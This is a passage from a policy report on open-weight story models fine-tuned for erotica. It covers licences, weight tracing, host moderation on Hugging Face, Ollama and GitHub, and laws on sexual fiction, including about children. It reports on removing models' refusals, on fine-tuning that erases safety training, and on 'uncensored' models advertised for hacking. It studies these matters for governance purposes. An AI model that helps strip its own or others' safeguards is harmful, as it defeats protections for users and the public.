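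That calculation doesn't prove the fine-tuning would succeed, since nobody knows how much text a thoroughly filtered model would need to write erotica well. Filtering would probably be a real obstacle for people with little text or money, such as Pygmalion's makers, who had 56 megabytes of dialogue. But only one person has to pay for the longer training. Once that person publishes the retrained model, others can fine-tune it cheaply or merge it with their own models.

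A user can also supply some of the missing material without any training, for example by pasting several pages of explicit prose into a story model for it to continue. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use biological facts from a passage in the prompt, and there is no obvious reason why a model couldn't pick up vocabulary and style in the same way.

### Licences

A licence can forbid what a developer can't prevent. The licences of the models that hobbyists have used most differ considerably:

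- Meta released OPT, the base of some early Erebus models, for non-commercial research. A hobbyist who gave away an erotic model was not selling it, but could hardly call it research either.
- Meta's licence for Llama 2 allows fine-tuning and most commercial use. Its use policy prohibits illegal content, including the sexual exploitation of children, but doesn't list erotic fiction about adults.
- The terms that Google attached to its first Gemma models in 2024 go further. They prohibit sexually explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification, and mention sexual chatbots as an example, but they exempt artistic work.

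Under the 2024 Gemma terms, a novelist and a role-player could generate the same scene and only one of them would be in breach. Terms can change between versions, so the 2024 terms don't settle whether hobbyists who fine-tuned Gemma 4 broke any rule. EleutherAI released GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B under a standard open-source licence that has no rules about content.

It is unclear whether Meta or Google has ever enforced its terms against an adult-fiction model. Featherless openly rents out a version of Erebus built on Llama 2, but Llama 2's policy may not forbid adult fiction, so this is poor evidence of lax enforcement.

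Licence terms would be hard to enforce. Many makers use pseudonyms, and some earn nothing from their models, so a lawsuit would cost far more than it could recover. The developer also can't see what someone generates at home. A licence probably has most effect on businesses, which have names, addresses and customers. It also gives the developer grounds to complain to a site that hosts a retrained model, but if the site removes the model's page, copies will usually remain elsewhere.

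### Tracing a model's ancestry

To enforce a licence, a developer first has to show that a model was built from its own. Makers usually say so on the model's page, often with a link to the original. If they don't, the weights can provide evidence, because fine-tuning normally changes them only slightly.

A simple test compares the difference between two models with the size of the original:

d = ‖W(suspect) − W(original)‖ ÷ ‖W(original)‖

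The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An exact copy gives d = 0, and an ordinary fine-tune should give a small number. Two models with the same layout but separate training have roughly unrelated weights, so d will be near √2, or about 1.41. Compression adds only small rounding errors. A merge of two models with the same ancestor should also stay close to that ancestor.

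Sometimes even this is unnecessary. Gryphe's restyled Gemma differs from Google's in only one matrix, so comparing the files directly would identify the original.

Comparing weights doesn't reveal what text a maker used or who the maker was. It also doesn't detect when one model imitates another's prose. Magnum imitates the prose of Anthropic's Claude, but its weights come from an open-weight model, so a comparison would lead to that model's developer and not to Anthropic. Tracing is useful mainly for public models whose makers aren't trying very hard to hide, because a determined maker may be able to disguise a model's weights, and nobody can compare a model that its owner never publishes.

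### Keeping the weights private

A developer can dependably keep people from retraining its model at home only by withholding the weights. It can then filter what the model writes, close accounts and withdraw a faulty version.

Even this doesn't guarantee that the refusals survive if the company lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 this way, and OpenAI's checks in 2023 didn't stop any of their training sets, including the openly harmful ones. When the researchers mixed 500 examples of safe behaviour into the harmless Alpaca data, 19.7% of replies after fine-tuning got the worst grade, compared with 31.8% without those examples. A company can add such examples to every customer's training data, and it can inspect or reject what customers upload.

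If a developer withholds a model's weights, researchers can't study the model directly and users can't run it privately at home, even if they have nothing to do with erotica. Withholding new weights also doesn't affect models that are already public. Hobbyists have moved from EleutherAI's models to Meta's and then to Google's, so if one developer stops releasing weights, they will probably switch to a competitor's models.

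### Does one more release matter?

Developers who publish weights can argue that their model adds little to a danger that already exists. The harm from a release is the harm people do with the new model minus the harm they would have done with existing models. If the new model is no better, cheaper or easier to use than those, its release adds almost no harm, however badly some people use it.

This argument is strong for explicit fiction. Several thousand distinct unfiltered models are already available, and some have written competent sex scenes for years. The test of Apertus, the Swiss model, with its refusals removed supported the same argument about help with crimes, and fiction is probably not very different.

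The argument is weaker for a model that is clearly better than earlier ones. A role-play model that remembers a long relationship and runs on a phone could attract people who found earlier models clumsy, and some of them could find it harder to stop using. New releases also affect the supply of altered models, if *Uncensored AI in the Wild* is right that a shortage of notable base models slowed growth in mid-2025.

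Every developer can also make the same argument about its own model. Ten releases may each look harmless compared with the one before, yet together make a large difference. A fairer comparison is with what would be available in a year or two if developers held back, but that is much harder to estimate because it depends on what competitors would do. WYSU cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. One company's restraint might therefore delay a capability by only months, unless developers of open-weight models also held back.

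The argument also depends on the type of danger. If a new model were the first public one able to explain how to carry out a certain kind of attack, its release would add a great deal of risk. Public models can already write erotic fiction, so another one that can do so adds much less. This is a good reason for developers to focus their filtering on subjects like biological weapons, where filtering has worked in tests and the knowledge is not yet in every model.

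## What do model hosts and story services moderate, and what do they miss?

After a developer releases a model, other companies decide how easy it is to get. One site hosts the file, another may list a compressed copy, and a third may rent out the computer that runs it. Any of them can refuse a model or a user, but each sees only its own part of the process. Hugging Face, the host most hobbyists depend on, sees the model files but not the stories people generate with them.

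### What Hugging Face prohibits

Hugging Face doesn't appear to ban explicit fiction about adults. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, a page from an archive of companies' terms, quotes Hugging Face's list of restricted content. The list includes any sexual content involving minors, sexual content used for harassment or created without explicit consent, other people's private information, and material that infringes copyright.

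Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) calls consent a core value and applies it both to what visitors see and to how people are represented. That standard rules out an image model of a real actress unless she agreed to it, but allows a story model that writes about invented adults if visitors get a warning first.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warned that Australians were using models from Hugging Face to make child sexual exploitation material. eSafety reports that the company then tightened its terms for all account holders. In August 2026 the policy required uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could be used to generate such material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

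The phrase "could be used" literally covers almost any capable language model, including the official releases from Meta and Google, so the rule depends on what counts as an appropriate step. For example, a maker of adult fiction models could remove every story about children from the training text, or try to keep the original model's refusals on that one subject.

If someone breaks the rules, Hugging Face can disable the model or suspend the account. Another clause, also quoted by ConductAtlas, lets the company moderate content outside its listed categories. This helps it respond to new dangers but makes its decisions harder for uploaders to predict.

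Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face for a legal or ethical problem. The report opens a public discussion, according to the company's help page, *Moderation*. This works well for a missing licence or a broken file, but poorly for a model that readily writes illegal text about children, because any visitor can learn from the report what the model can do.

Authors can separately file a copyright notice. If the uploader contests it, the author has 14 US business days to take legal action. But an author first has to find out that a model was trained on her stories, which is difficult if the maker doesn't list the training text and nearly impossible after several merges.

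### The adult-content label

On Hugging Face, makers can add a "Not-For-All-Audiences" label to a model's page. Visitors then see a warning and have to click "View Content" to continue, but they can turn the warning off permanently in their settings. The warning doesn't check anyone's age, and someone who downloads the model with a one-line command may never see it.

The label depends mostly on makers being honest, with some help from other users. *Reports on the Hub*, Hugging Face's study of user reports, describes people pointing out missing labels and owners promptly adding them. Staff also point out missing labels. In no-mad's *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, a Hugging Face employee asks for the label on a model whose name already marked it as adult. The employee could have disabled the model over its subject but asked only for a warning, which suggests that the company accepts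 such models in practice.

Hugging Face has a good argument for leaving labelled models alone. If it started removing every model with the label, makers would stop using the label. Readers who want to avoid explicit material would lose the warning, and researchers would find adult models even harder to count.

### GPT-4chan

The best-known case of Hugging Face disabling a language model involved hate speech. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, fine-tuned GPT-J on millions of posts from a racist board on the anonymous forum 4chan. In June 2022 he let the model, GPT-4chan, post on that board without telling anyone it was a program. He also published the weights on Hugging Face, which first restricted access and then disabled the model.

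Tech Policy Press' *AI's Content Moderation Moment Is Here* uses the case to show that hosting is a separate point of moderation. The host decides whether people should be able to get the model at all, while a company that runs a chatbot decides what it may write.

Like the early adult-fiction models, GPT-4chan was an EleutherAI model fine-tuned on a large collection of text that many people would find offensive. Yet Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan and still hosts versions of Erebus, one of those adult-fiction models. The company has said that it considers a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. GPT-4chan did badly on all three, since its developer, Yannic Kilcher, had already tested it on people without their consent.

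The case is weak evidence of what would happen to a story model today, because it came a year before the 2023 policy and Delangue can't personally attend to every model. Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes model hosts as lowering technical barriers for hundreds of thousands of users. By September 2026, Hugging Face had more than 18 million users and 3 million models.

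### One takedown among thousands of models

The most recent evidence of how Hugging Face enforces its policy is about hacking. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models with tags showing that someone had removed their refusals. That was about 0.2% of everything on the site when he made the count in July.

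Hugging Face bans models designed to break into computer systems or write malicious code. In early October it took down a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 that had been altered to remove refusals and had a name advertising it for offensive hacking. Another such version by the same maker, whose name didn't mention hacking, stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The maker reported that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

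Hugging Face also left up other makers' models that were openly advertised for offensive hacking, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware. These cases don't fit a policy of judging models by their names, which the earlier examples suggest. Hugging Face may simply act on the complaints it receives. It didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

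People who remove refusals from models argue that the change isn't meant for any particular use. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for doing it, says it "turns a model into an answering machine". His argument has some merit for fiction, because a novelist and a criminal could download the same file. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but objects to a large public site distributing models with the safeguards already removed. His objection is stronger for hacking than for erotica, since most people who download an erotic model want something lawful.

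Huang (2026), who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. He promised that the site would stay open to models "from every model builder". Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) says the sale is expected to close in the first half of 2027, so Nvidia isn't yet responsible for what the site removes.

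The purchase strengthens one objection to stricter rules. About two-thirds of the uncensored models in the study by Lin and colleagues were not on any of the five other platforms they searched. If Nvidia decided that adult fiction was bad for business, Nvidia alone could make most of these models much harder to find, including those that people use only for lawful stories.

### Training data, description or outputs?

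Hugging Face judges a model mainly by its evident purpose, which it learns mostly from the name and description. It can also count training data against a model, as it did with GPT-4chan. Uploaders have to reduce the risk of illegal outputs, but there is no sign that Hugging Face routinely runs text models to check what they write.

Hugging Face could check the apps that run on its own servers, called Spaces, which let visitors use a model without downloading it. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics' audit of Spaces that edit images, found that only about 3% showed any safeguard. AI Forensics also prompted nine of the most popular models behind such apps to undress a computer-generated person, and seven did. In August it built a prototype that tested apps automatically and found more that could do this. MLex reported that the European Commission was examining the audit's findings.

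Staff sometimes act on hosted apps. In *Illegal or restricted content* (no-mad), an employee tells an app's owner that several people have complained about the content stored there. The employee accepts that the owner may not control how people use the app but asks for "some guardrails". Nobody could make the same request about a file that people run at home.

Testing downloadable text models would be affordable. Loading a compressed model and running 100 test prompts might take ten minutes on a graphics card that rents for $3 an hour. At that rate, testing the 12,182 models that 10a Labs counted would take about 2,000 hours and cost roughly $6,000. Some of the models are too big for one card and would cost more to test, but even several times that sum is small for a company worth $12.93 billion.

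A failed test is hard to interpret. A base model will continue almost any opening, so EleutherAI's original models would probably fail a test for illegal sexual text along with the erotic ones. The test might also produce the text that the rule prohibits, which could be a crime in some countries. A more useful test would compare a fine-tuned model with its original. If the fine-tuned model adds children to sexual scenes that mention only adults, for example, something is wrong with its training text.

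Malware is much easier to find than a model's ability to write a particular scene. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a researcher's scan in November of all 3,273,389 public model pages on the site. The scan found five that carried malicious code, including two models advertised as "uncensored", and Hugging Face disabled them. Malware is a fixed sequence of bytes inside the file, while the ability to write a scene is spread over billions of weights and shows only when somebody runs the model.

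### Ollama and GitHub

One of those five malicious models was still available in Ollama's registry after Hugging Face had disabled it, even though removing malware is uncontroversial. 10a Labs says uncensored models persist in a similar way because redistributors keep copies under separate accounts and on both sites.

Ollama's registry matters because it makes models easy to install. 10a Labs found that programmers' use of uncensored models grew along with the registry rather than with the number of models on Hugging Face. If Ollama removed a popular model, many casual users would probably switch to another one. But the Ollama program can also load models directly from Hugging Face, so removing a model would mostly hide it from people who browse the registry. There seems to be no published study of how Ollama reviews what its models can write.

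GitHub, the site for sharing code, has stricter written rules than Hugging Face. It bans sexualised depictions of minors in any form, including "textual fantasies" and AI-generated content. It also restricts graphic sexual text about adults that has little purpose beyond arousal, but may make exceptions for artistic or educational work. For AI projects, GitHub considers context, including how a project is configured and marketed.

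Despite these rules, 10a Labs found 92 erotic projects on the site. This isn't necessarily a failure of enforcement, because a program that connects a user to an erotic model may contain no erotic text itself.

In 2025 the Australian regulator, eSafety, considered GitHub a platform for distributing models, which would give it duties to prevent misuse. GitHub replied that it blocks ordinary files above 100 mebibytes and caps files in its separate large-file service at 2 to 5 gibibytes each. It also said that a company can't detect misuse of a model it doesn't run. Their letters are in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026).

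The regulator answered that it didn't matter if GitHub was "ill-suited" to sharing models, as long as users could still share them there. Many role-play models would fit in a single 5-gibibyte file, which could hold a compressed model with nearly 9 billion weights at darkc0de's 0.6 gigabytes per billion, and users can split larger models into several files. But GitHub was right about the limits of detection, which also apply to Hugging Face whenever someone downloads a model.

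### Why rented models are different

A company that rents out a model handles every prompt and reply, so it can filter the text before the customer sees it and close the account of someone who keeps asking for illegal material. When the model runs on a private computer, no company handles the text, so none can filter it or cut off the user.

Some rental companies market their models as unrestricted. Venice.ai sells access to a model called Venice Role Play Uncensored for $0.50 per million tokens sent, according to 10a Labs. It also paid the creator of the Dolphin models to produce a version that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Community redistributors then made 73 copies of that version. Venice.ai can filter its own customers' use or ban them, but it can do nothing about people who run one of the copies.

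Output filters bring back the problem that AI Dungeon had in 2021, when its filter flagged innocent stories. Even an accurate filter will flag more lawful text than illegal text if illegal text is rare enough. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of every million replies are illegal, and that a filter catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of lawful replies. It will flag 950 illegal replies and 9,990 lawful ones, so about 91% of the flags will be wrong.

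Writers of long stories are more likely to encounter a false alarm. If each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a story of 500 replies has a 39% chance of at least one.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. AI Dungeon's current system can quietly swap a flagged reply for another, which barely affects the writer. A false alarm is serious if the company bans the account or has an employee read the whole story. A service could reasonably use a sensitive filter as long as a flag only blocks one reply, and require much stronger evidence before a person reads anything.

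AI Horde, the volunteer network, is harder to moderate. Its central server receives each request before passing it to a volunteer's computer, so it can check the wording and block the request. The network has used a word filter this way against sexual requests involving children, mainly for images. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well the filter works on long stories, where the dangerous part may be a character's age mentioned 20 pages earlier.

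### Character sites, app stores and payment companies

Character-sharing sites can read every character card and remove any that break their rules. Janitor.ai, for example, bans sexualised minors, sexual violence, gore and bestiality, according to 404 Media. Such rules probably have some effect, since Graphika found far fewer characters labelled as sexualised minors on the stricter sites, though some makers disguise a character's age.

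The company that supplies a site's model can also intervene. In 2023 OpenAI sent Janitor.ai a cease-and-desist letter, and the site's administrators had to start running their own model. OpenAI protected its service from explicit role-play but lost whatever oversight it had over the site's users. Cutting off a permissive site may move its users to a model that refuses fewer requests.

Broad rules also affect lawful writing. Character.AI's terms prohibited anything the company alone judged "vulgar" or "obscene", which could cover much published literature. It is also hard to separate users by taste, as Replika found in 2023. Changes to its filters led its chatbots to make sexual advances to people who had never wanted any. A few weeks later, the company tightened the filters again and cut back romance for everyone.

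App stores strongly influence companion apps because most people install apps through Apple or Google. Both have long excluded pornographic apps, and 404 Media named the stores as one reason for Character.AI's strictness. A store's reviewers can try an app before approving it, but they don't see users' later conversations, and the company can change the model behind the app without changing the app. Websites and programs on a home computer mostly don't go through the stores.

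Payment companies can pressure a business without reading any of its stories. The clearest example is Civitai, a site mainly for image models. Payment processors pushed it to ban models of real people in May 2025, and it deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had uploaded about 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. The ban may have made the other 90% harder to find, but some could be on sites that the reporter didn't search.

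Hugging Face did not respond consistently to the re-uploads or to similar image models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of image models openly labelled in their file names as being for pornography of female celebrities, in clear breach of the consent rule. If models with such names stay up, a story model with a neutral description is unlikely to attract attention.

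Pressure on payments is also a blunt way to control lawful erotica. A few card companies handle most online purchases, and they have little reason to defend a small customer who brings them complaints. They could force a rental service to drop adult fiction that no court would ban, but they cannot put that pressure on a hobbyist who gives a model away.

### One model and everyone who handles it

Suppose a maker fine-tunes an open-weight model on 50,000 adult stories without checking them all, and publishes it with the adult label but without the training text. The model writes competent sex scenes between adults, but given a different opening, it also writes sexual text about a child that is illegal where the user lives. A novelist uses the model for a book about a failing marriage, and another person uses it to generate the illegal text.

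| Who handles the model or its users | What they could know | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The file, its description and label, and how many people downloaded it; what it writes, if staff test it | Ask the maker to fix it, restrict access or disable it |
| Ollama's registry | The file and its description | Remove its own copy |
| Rental service | Everything both customers write | Block replies or close an account |
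| AI Horde | Requests and replies as they pass through | Refuse a request; it can't supervise the volunteer |
| Character site | The character cards that users publish | Remove a card |
| App store | How the app behaved when reviewers tried it | Reject or remove the app |
| Payment company | That a customer paid for an adult service | Stop handling payments for the business |

Hugging Face would see two downloads of the same file and couldn't tell from its records which was the novelist's. If the company tested the model and found the problem, it could ask the maker to clean up the training text and publish a new version. Old copies would survive, but this would still be worthwhile because many later users would get the better version, including people who might otherwise have received illegal text without asking for it.

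Only the rental service and AI Horde could see the illegal text as the model wrote it. The rental service is in a better position to act, since it usually knows who is paying. But it has to run its filter on the novelist's drafts as well to find the illegal text. If the other user expects this, he will probably run the model at home.

At that point, only software on his own computer, such as a scanner built into the operating system, could monitor him. The scanner would have to inspect the private writing of everyone who used that operating system, which would produce false alarms, and he could avoid it by installing a different operating system. Police may find the stories if they seize the computer, because programs like SillyTavern save conversations. But they would need some other reason to search it, and he would already have written the stories by then.

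## What does the law say about generated sexual text and those who supply the models?

In most Western countries adults can lawfully write and read explicit fiction about other adults, and using a language model doesn't change that. Some countries punish anyone who keeps sexual fiction about children, while others punish only people who share it. Very little law applies to the people who make story models, because legislators have mostly written rules for images or for companies that run online services.

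### Explicit fiction about adults

In the United States, sexual text about adults is generally illegal only if it is obscene. The Supreme Court set the test in *Miller v. California* (1973), and a work has to meet all three conditions:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, shameful or unhealthy) interest in sex.
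- It describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Prosecutions over purely written fiction are "very rare", according to Techdirt's *Court Finds Fantasy Stories Obscene*, and the best-known ones involve stories about children.

In England and Wales, the Obscene Publications Act 1959 makes it a crime to publish text or pictures that tend to "deprave and corrupt" their likely readers. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Obscene Publications*, a case is unlikely if the sexual activity is consensual, causes no serious harm and has no link to another crime, and the likely audience is adult. That protects most erotica. A violent mafia romance is less clearly safe because realistic depictions of non-consensual sex are likely to be obscene under that guidance, although bookshops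 sell many novels that contain them.

Text about a real adult usually becomes a legal problem only when someone uses it against that person. A Massachusetts man who built chatbots of a woman he was stalking pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, which would have been the same offence if he had written the chatbots' messages himself.

### Written stories about children in the United States

Federal child pornography law covers only visual depictions, so prosecutors who bring a case over a story have to prove that it is obscene, and its subject alone isn't enough. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that appeared to show minors, because it covered images that were neither obscene nor made using real children.

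The main recent case on text is Thomas Arthur's. He ran a website with more than 25,000 erotic stories by several thousand authors and charged for full access. In 2021 a jury convicted him over five stories by other people, three drawings, and the business as a whole, which included two stories of his own. In *United States of America versus Thomas Alan Arthur* (2022), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld every conviction based on text and reversed one based on a drawing. The judges found that the stories, unlike novels such as *Lolita*, consisted almost entirely of sexual violence and had hardly any plot.

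The court also noted that the defence had barely contested the first two conditions of the Miller test and that no expert had testified on any of them. The trial judge had excluded Arthur's only expert. The case shows that written fiction can lead to prison, but it is a poor guide to less extreme stories. The original sentence was 40 years, half of it for the drawing that the appeal court found was not obscene.

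Readers may also risk prosecution. Prosecutors told the Fifth Circuit that everyone who had used Arthur's site could face felony charges, and the judges cited this as a reason to review the material with special care. The defendant in the Fourth Circuit's *US v. Dwight Whorley* (2008) had received obscene cartoons on a computer. He also faced 20 counts over emails that described the abuse of children in words, according to John T. Floyd's *Obscene Emails and Cartoons Not Protected by First Amendment*, a law firm's account.

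Someone who never sends or receives the text has a stronger defence. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish a person just for having obscene material at home. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that ruling to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, but let charges of producing and distributing them go ahead. The government appealed. A story that stays on the computer that generated it should have at least as strong a claim to protection as those images.

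### Canada and Australia

Canada's Criminal Code goes further than American law. It prohibits possessing, as well as publishing, written material that advocates illegal sexual activity with someone under 18 or mainly describes such activity for a sexual purpose. The Code allows a defence for work that has a legitimate purpose, such as art or education, and doesn't put children at undue risk.

In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), Canada's Supreme Court upheld the ban on possessing child pornography but made an exception for written material that a person has created alone and keeps only for personal use. It isn't clear whether this exception protects a story generated by a language model. A court could treat the model as a writing tool, like a word processor, or it could find that someone who typed one sentence and got ten pages back did not create those pages. The exception exists to protect private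 thought and self-expression, so a user who writes half the scenes and rewrites the rest should have a stronger case than one who typed only a prompt.

In 2020 a Quebec judge acquitted Yvan Godbout, a horror novelist charged over a passage describing abuse, and found part of the law's definition unconstitutional.

Australia has the strictest rules of the countries compared here. In New South Wales, child abuse material includes text that describes a person who is, appears to be or is implied to be a child in a sexual context, if reasonable people would find the text offensive in all the circumstances. The court must consider any literary merit. It is a crime to produce, share or possess such material, and there is no general exception for private writing.

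A recent case tested the words "implied to be". In March 2025, Sydney author Lauren Mastrosa sent advance copies of an erotic novel to a small number of readers. Its main character is 18 but role-plays as a toddler with an older man. The Independent's *Australian court rules that ‘undeniably offensive’ erotic novel constitutes child sex abuse material* reports that a magistrate found Mastrosa guilty of three charges. She received an 18-month community corrections order, and the conviction put her on the child protection register. 1News' *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book* (2026) reports that she immediately appealed against the conviction and sentence.

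If the conviction stands, typing "all characters are over 18" into a character card won't necessarily protect an Australian user. The character's conduct and description matter as well as the stated age.

### England, Wales and the European Union

English law mostly punishes publication, but courts interpret "publication" broadly. In *R v GS*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 2012, police had found nine logs of online chats in which the defendant and an unidentified person shared fantasies about abusing children. Everyone accepted that the events were imaginary. The trial judge compared the chat to two people talking alone in a room, called it revolting but not a crime, and stopped the case.

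The appeal judges disagreed, holding that sending a message to one person publishes it, even if nobody knows who that person is. The prosecution still has to prove that the message would tend to deprave and corrupt its reader. Prosecutors continue to bring such cases. JD Spicer Zeb Solicitors, a defence firm, describes a client who pleaded guilty over text messages to a casual partner in 2021 and 2022 and received an eight-month suspended sentence.

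Possessing written fantasy privately is generally not an offence in England and Wales. The Act covers possession only if the person means to publish the text for gain. One exception is text that gives advice on abusing children. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* calls such a text a "paedophile manual", and possessing one has been a crime since 2015. A model could write one, but a story that merely describes abuse wouldn't normally count.

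The European Union has no common rule on written fiction. Its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse defines the prohibited material as visual, so each member state decides how to treat text. Germany, for example, bans distributing pornographic text about children, but possession is an offence only if the material reproduces a real or realistic event.

### When the other person is a machine

Laws on obscene chat are based on the assumption that the recipient is a person. When a user role-plays with a language model at home, the user is the only human reader, and the model cannot be morally corrupted, so on the reasoning in *R v GS* the user has not published anything.

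A paid online service is in a different position because the company sends text back to its customer. English law counts the electronic transmission of stored data as publication, so a prosecutor could argue that the company has published the scene. The Act protects someone who hasn't examined the material and had no reasonable cause to suspect that it was obscene. A company that advertises that its model will write anything might find it hard to prove that it had no such cause.

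The table shows how these rules would probably apply to sexual fiction about children. The last column is an inference from the law, because there seems to be no reported prosecution anywhere based only on text written by a language model.

| Place | Keeping the text privately | Sharing it | Generating it with a model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal law) | Probably protected at home, but receiving it online can be a crime | A crime if obscene | Probably protected if nothing leaves the computer |
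| Canada | A crime, except for a person's own private writing | A crime, with a defence for art and other legitimate purposes | Depends on whether the user "created" the text |
| New South Wales | A crime if offensive | A crime if offensive | Probably counts as producing or possessing it |
| England and Wales | Generally lawful | A crime if obscene, even with one reader | Probably lawful unless the user shares it or it gives advice on abuse |
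| Germany | Generally lawful if purely fictional | A crime | Probably lawful unless the user shares it |

Such text may be illegal in some places despite the lack of prosecutions. Police rarely have a reason to search a private computer, and the people they do investigate often have illegal images too, which are easier to prosecute.

Long role-plays would also be difficult for courts, because the Miller test and the English test both require judging a work as a whole. If a user and a model exchange 500 messages over three months and five of them are extreme, it is unclear whether the "work" is the whole conversation, one scene or a single message. In *R v GS*, each charge covered the comments in a chat log, and the prosecution asked the court to consider those comments together. That approach would make it harder for a defendant to rely on innocent conversations from other days.

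### Duties on chatbot services

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to only some chatbots. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), guidance from the regulator Ofcom, lists three kinds of service that are covered: those that let users share content with each other, those that search several websites, and those that publish pornographic images, video or audio. A chatbot that only writes text to one user falls outside all three groups. The Act's age-check duties also exclude text-only pornography, so a British site can offer written erotic role-play without checking users' ages.

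Ministers plan to close part of this gap. On 8 December 2026 they opened a seven-week consultation on bringing standalone chatbots under the Act, using a power they gained earlier that year. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the consultation is about how to close the gap rather than whether to. According to the DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), companies would have to assess the risk that their services produce illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

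The change could affect companies that rent out role-play models, since their services generate replies directly from a model. Obscene text that encourages the abuse of children already counts as illegal content under the Act, so the new duties would cover such text as well as images. The change shouldn't affect lawful erotica. It also shouldn't affect a person using a model at home, because no company is providing the service.

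Some legislators wanted criminal penalties as well. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it an offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. In *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, RPC expected the government to oppose the change in the Commons because it preferred regulation. It is unclear how much of the proposal survived, but the government's December announcement mentions only the power to regulate chatbots.

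Australia already imposes wider duties. Since March 2026 its industry codes have required AI companion services that can produce sexual content to keep children away from it, including by checking ages. The codes cover sexual conversation as well as pictures, and companies that break them face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A separate standard, in force since December 2024, covers child abuse material and applies to sites that distribute models. eSafety relied on this standard in its argument with GitHub, and it is probably the clearest legal duty anywhere on sites that host text models.

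California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. As enacted, the law doesn't mention sexually explicit stories. People harmed by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

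Other American states rely on general age-check laws. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in June 2025. It applies to commercial websites if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. A site that hosts only erotic chatbots could meet that test, but Hugging Face almost certainly could not, because unfiltered models are a tiny share of what it hosts.

### The EU's one-third rule

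The EU AI Act requires "providers" of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, to document how they trained a model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training text. A hobbyist who fine-tunes such a model could in principle become a provider.

In practice almost none will. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The guidelines behind this rule, which the European Commission (2025) published in July of that year, include methods for estimating the amount from a model's size and training text. A common approximation is:

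C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For every token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections.

Take a model with 13 billion weights that its developer trained on 2 trillion tokens, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes it on 500 million tokens of fiction:

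- Original training: 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁸) = 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations
- Share of the original: about 0.025%

The number of weights cancels out, so the share is 500 million divided by 2 trillion. The hobbyist would need about 667 billion tokens to reach a third. If a data-centre card does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the fine-tuning costs about $80, and crossing the threshold would cost about $108,000.

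The third generation of Erebus is a real model of almost exactly this kind. Mr Seeker started from a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens and trained it on 2.3 billion more, about 0.12% of Meta's total. Merging models takes even less computing. Averaging two models with 13 billion weights each requires about 39 billion operations, half as many as training one of them on a single token.

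If a hobbyist doesn't know how much computing the original developer used, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations, according to the law firm Freshfields. The example above is still more than 800 times below that threshold. Some early base models were too small to count as general-purpose models under the Commission's usual test, which starts at 10²³ operations. By the same formula, EleutherAI used about 1.5 × 10²² operations for GPT-J.

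The rule isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on the rule, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

Measuring computing is a sensible way to decide who should write technical documents, but a bad way to find modifications that change what a model will write, since those can take very little computing. Lowering the threshold to 0.01% would cover the hobbyist in the example, but it would also cover thousands of people who adapt models for translation or customer service, and it would still miss merges.

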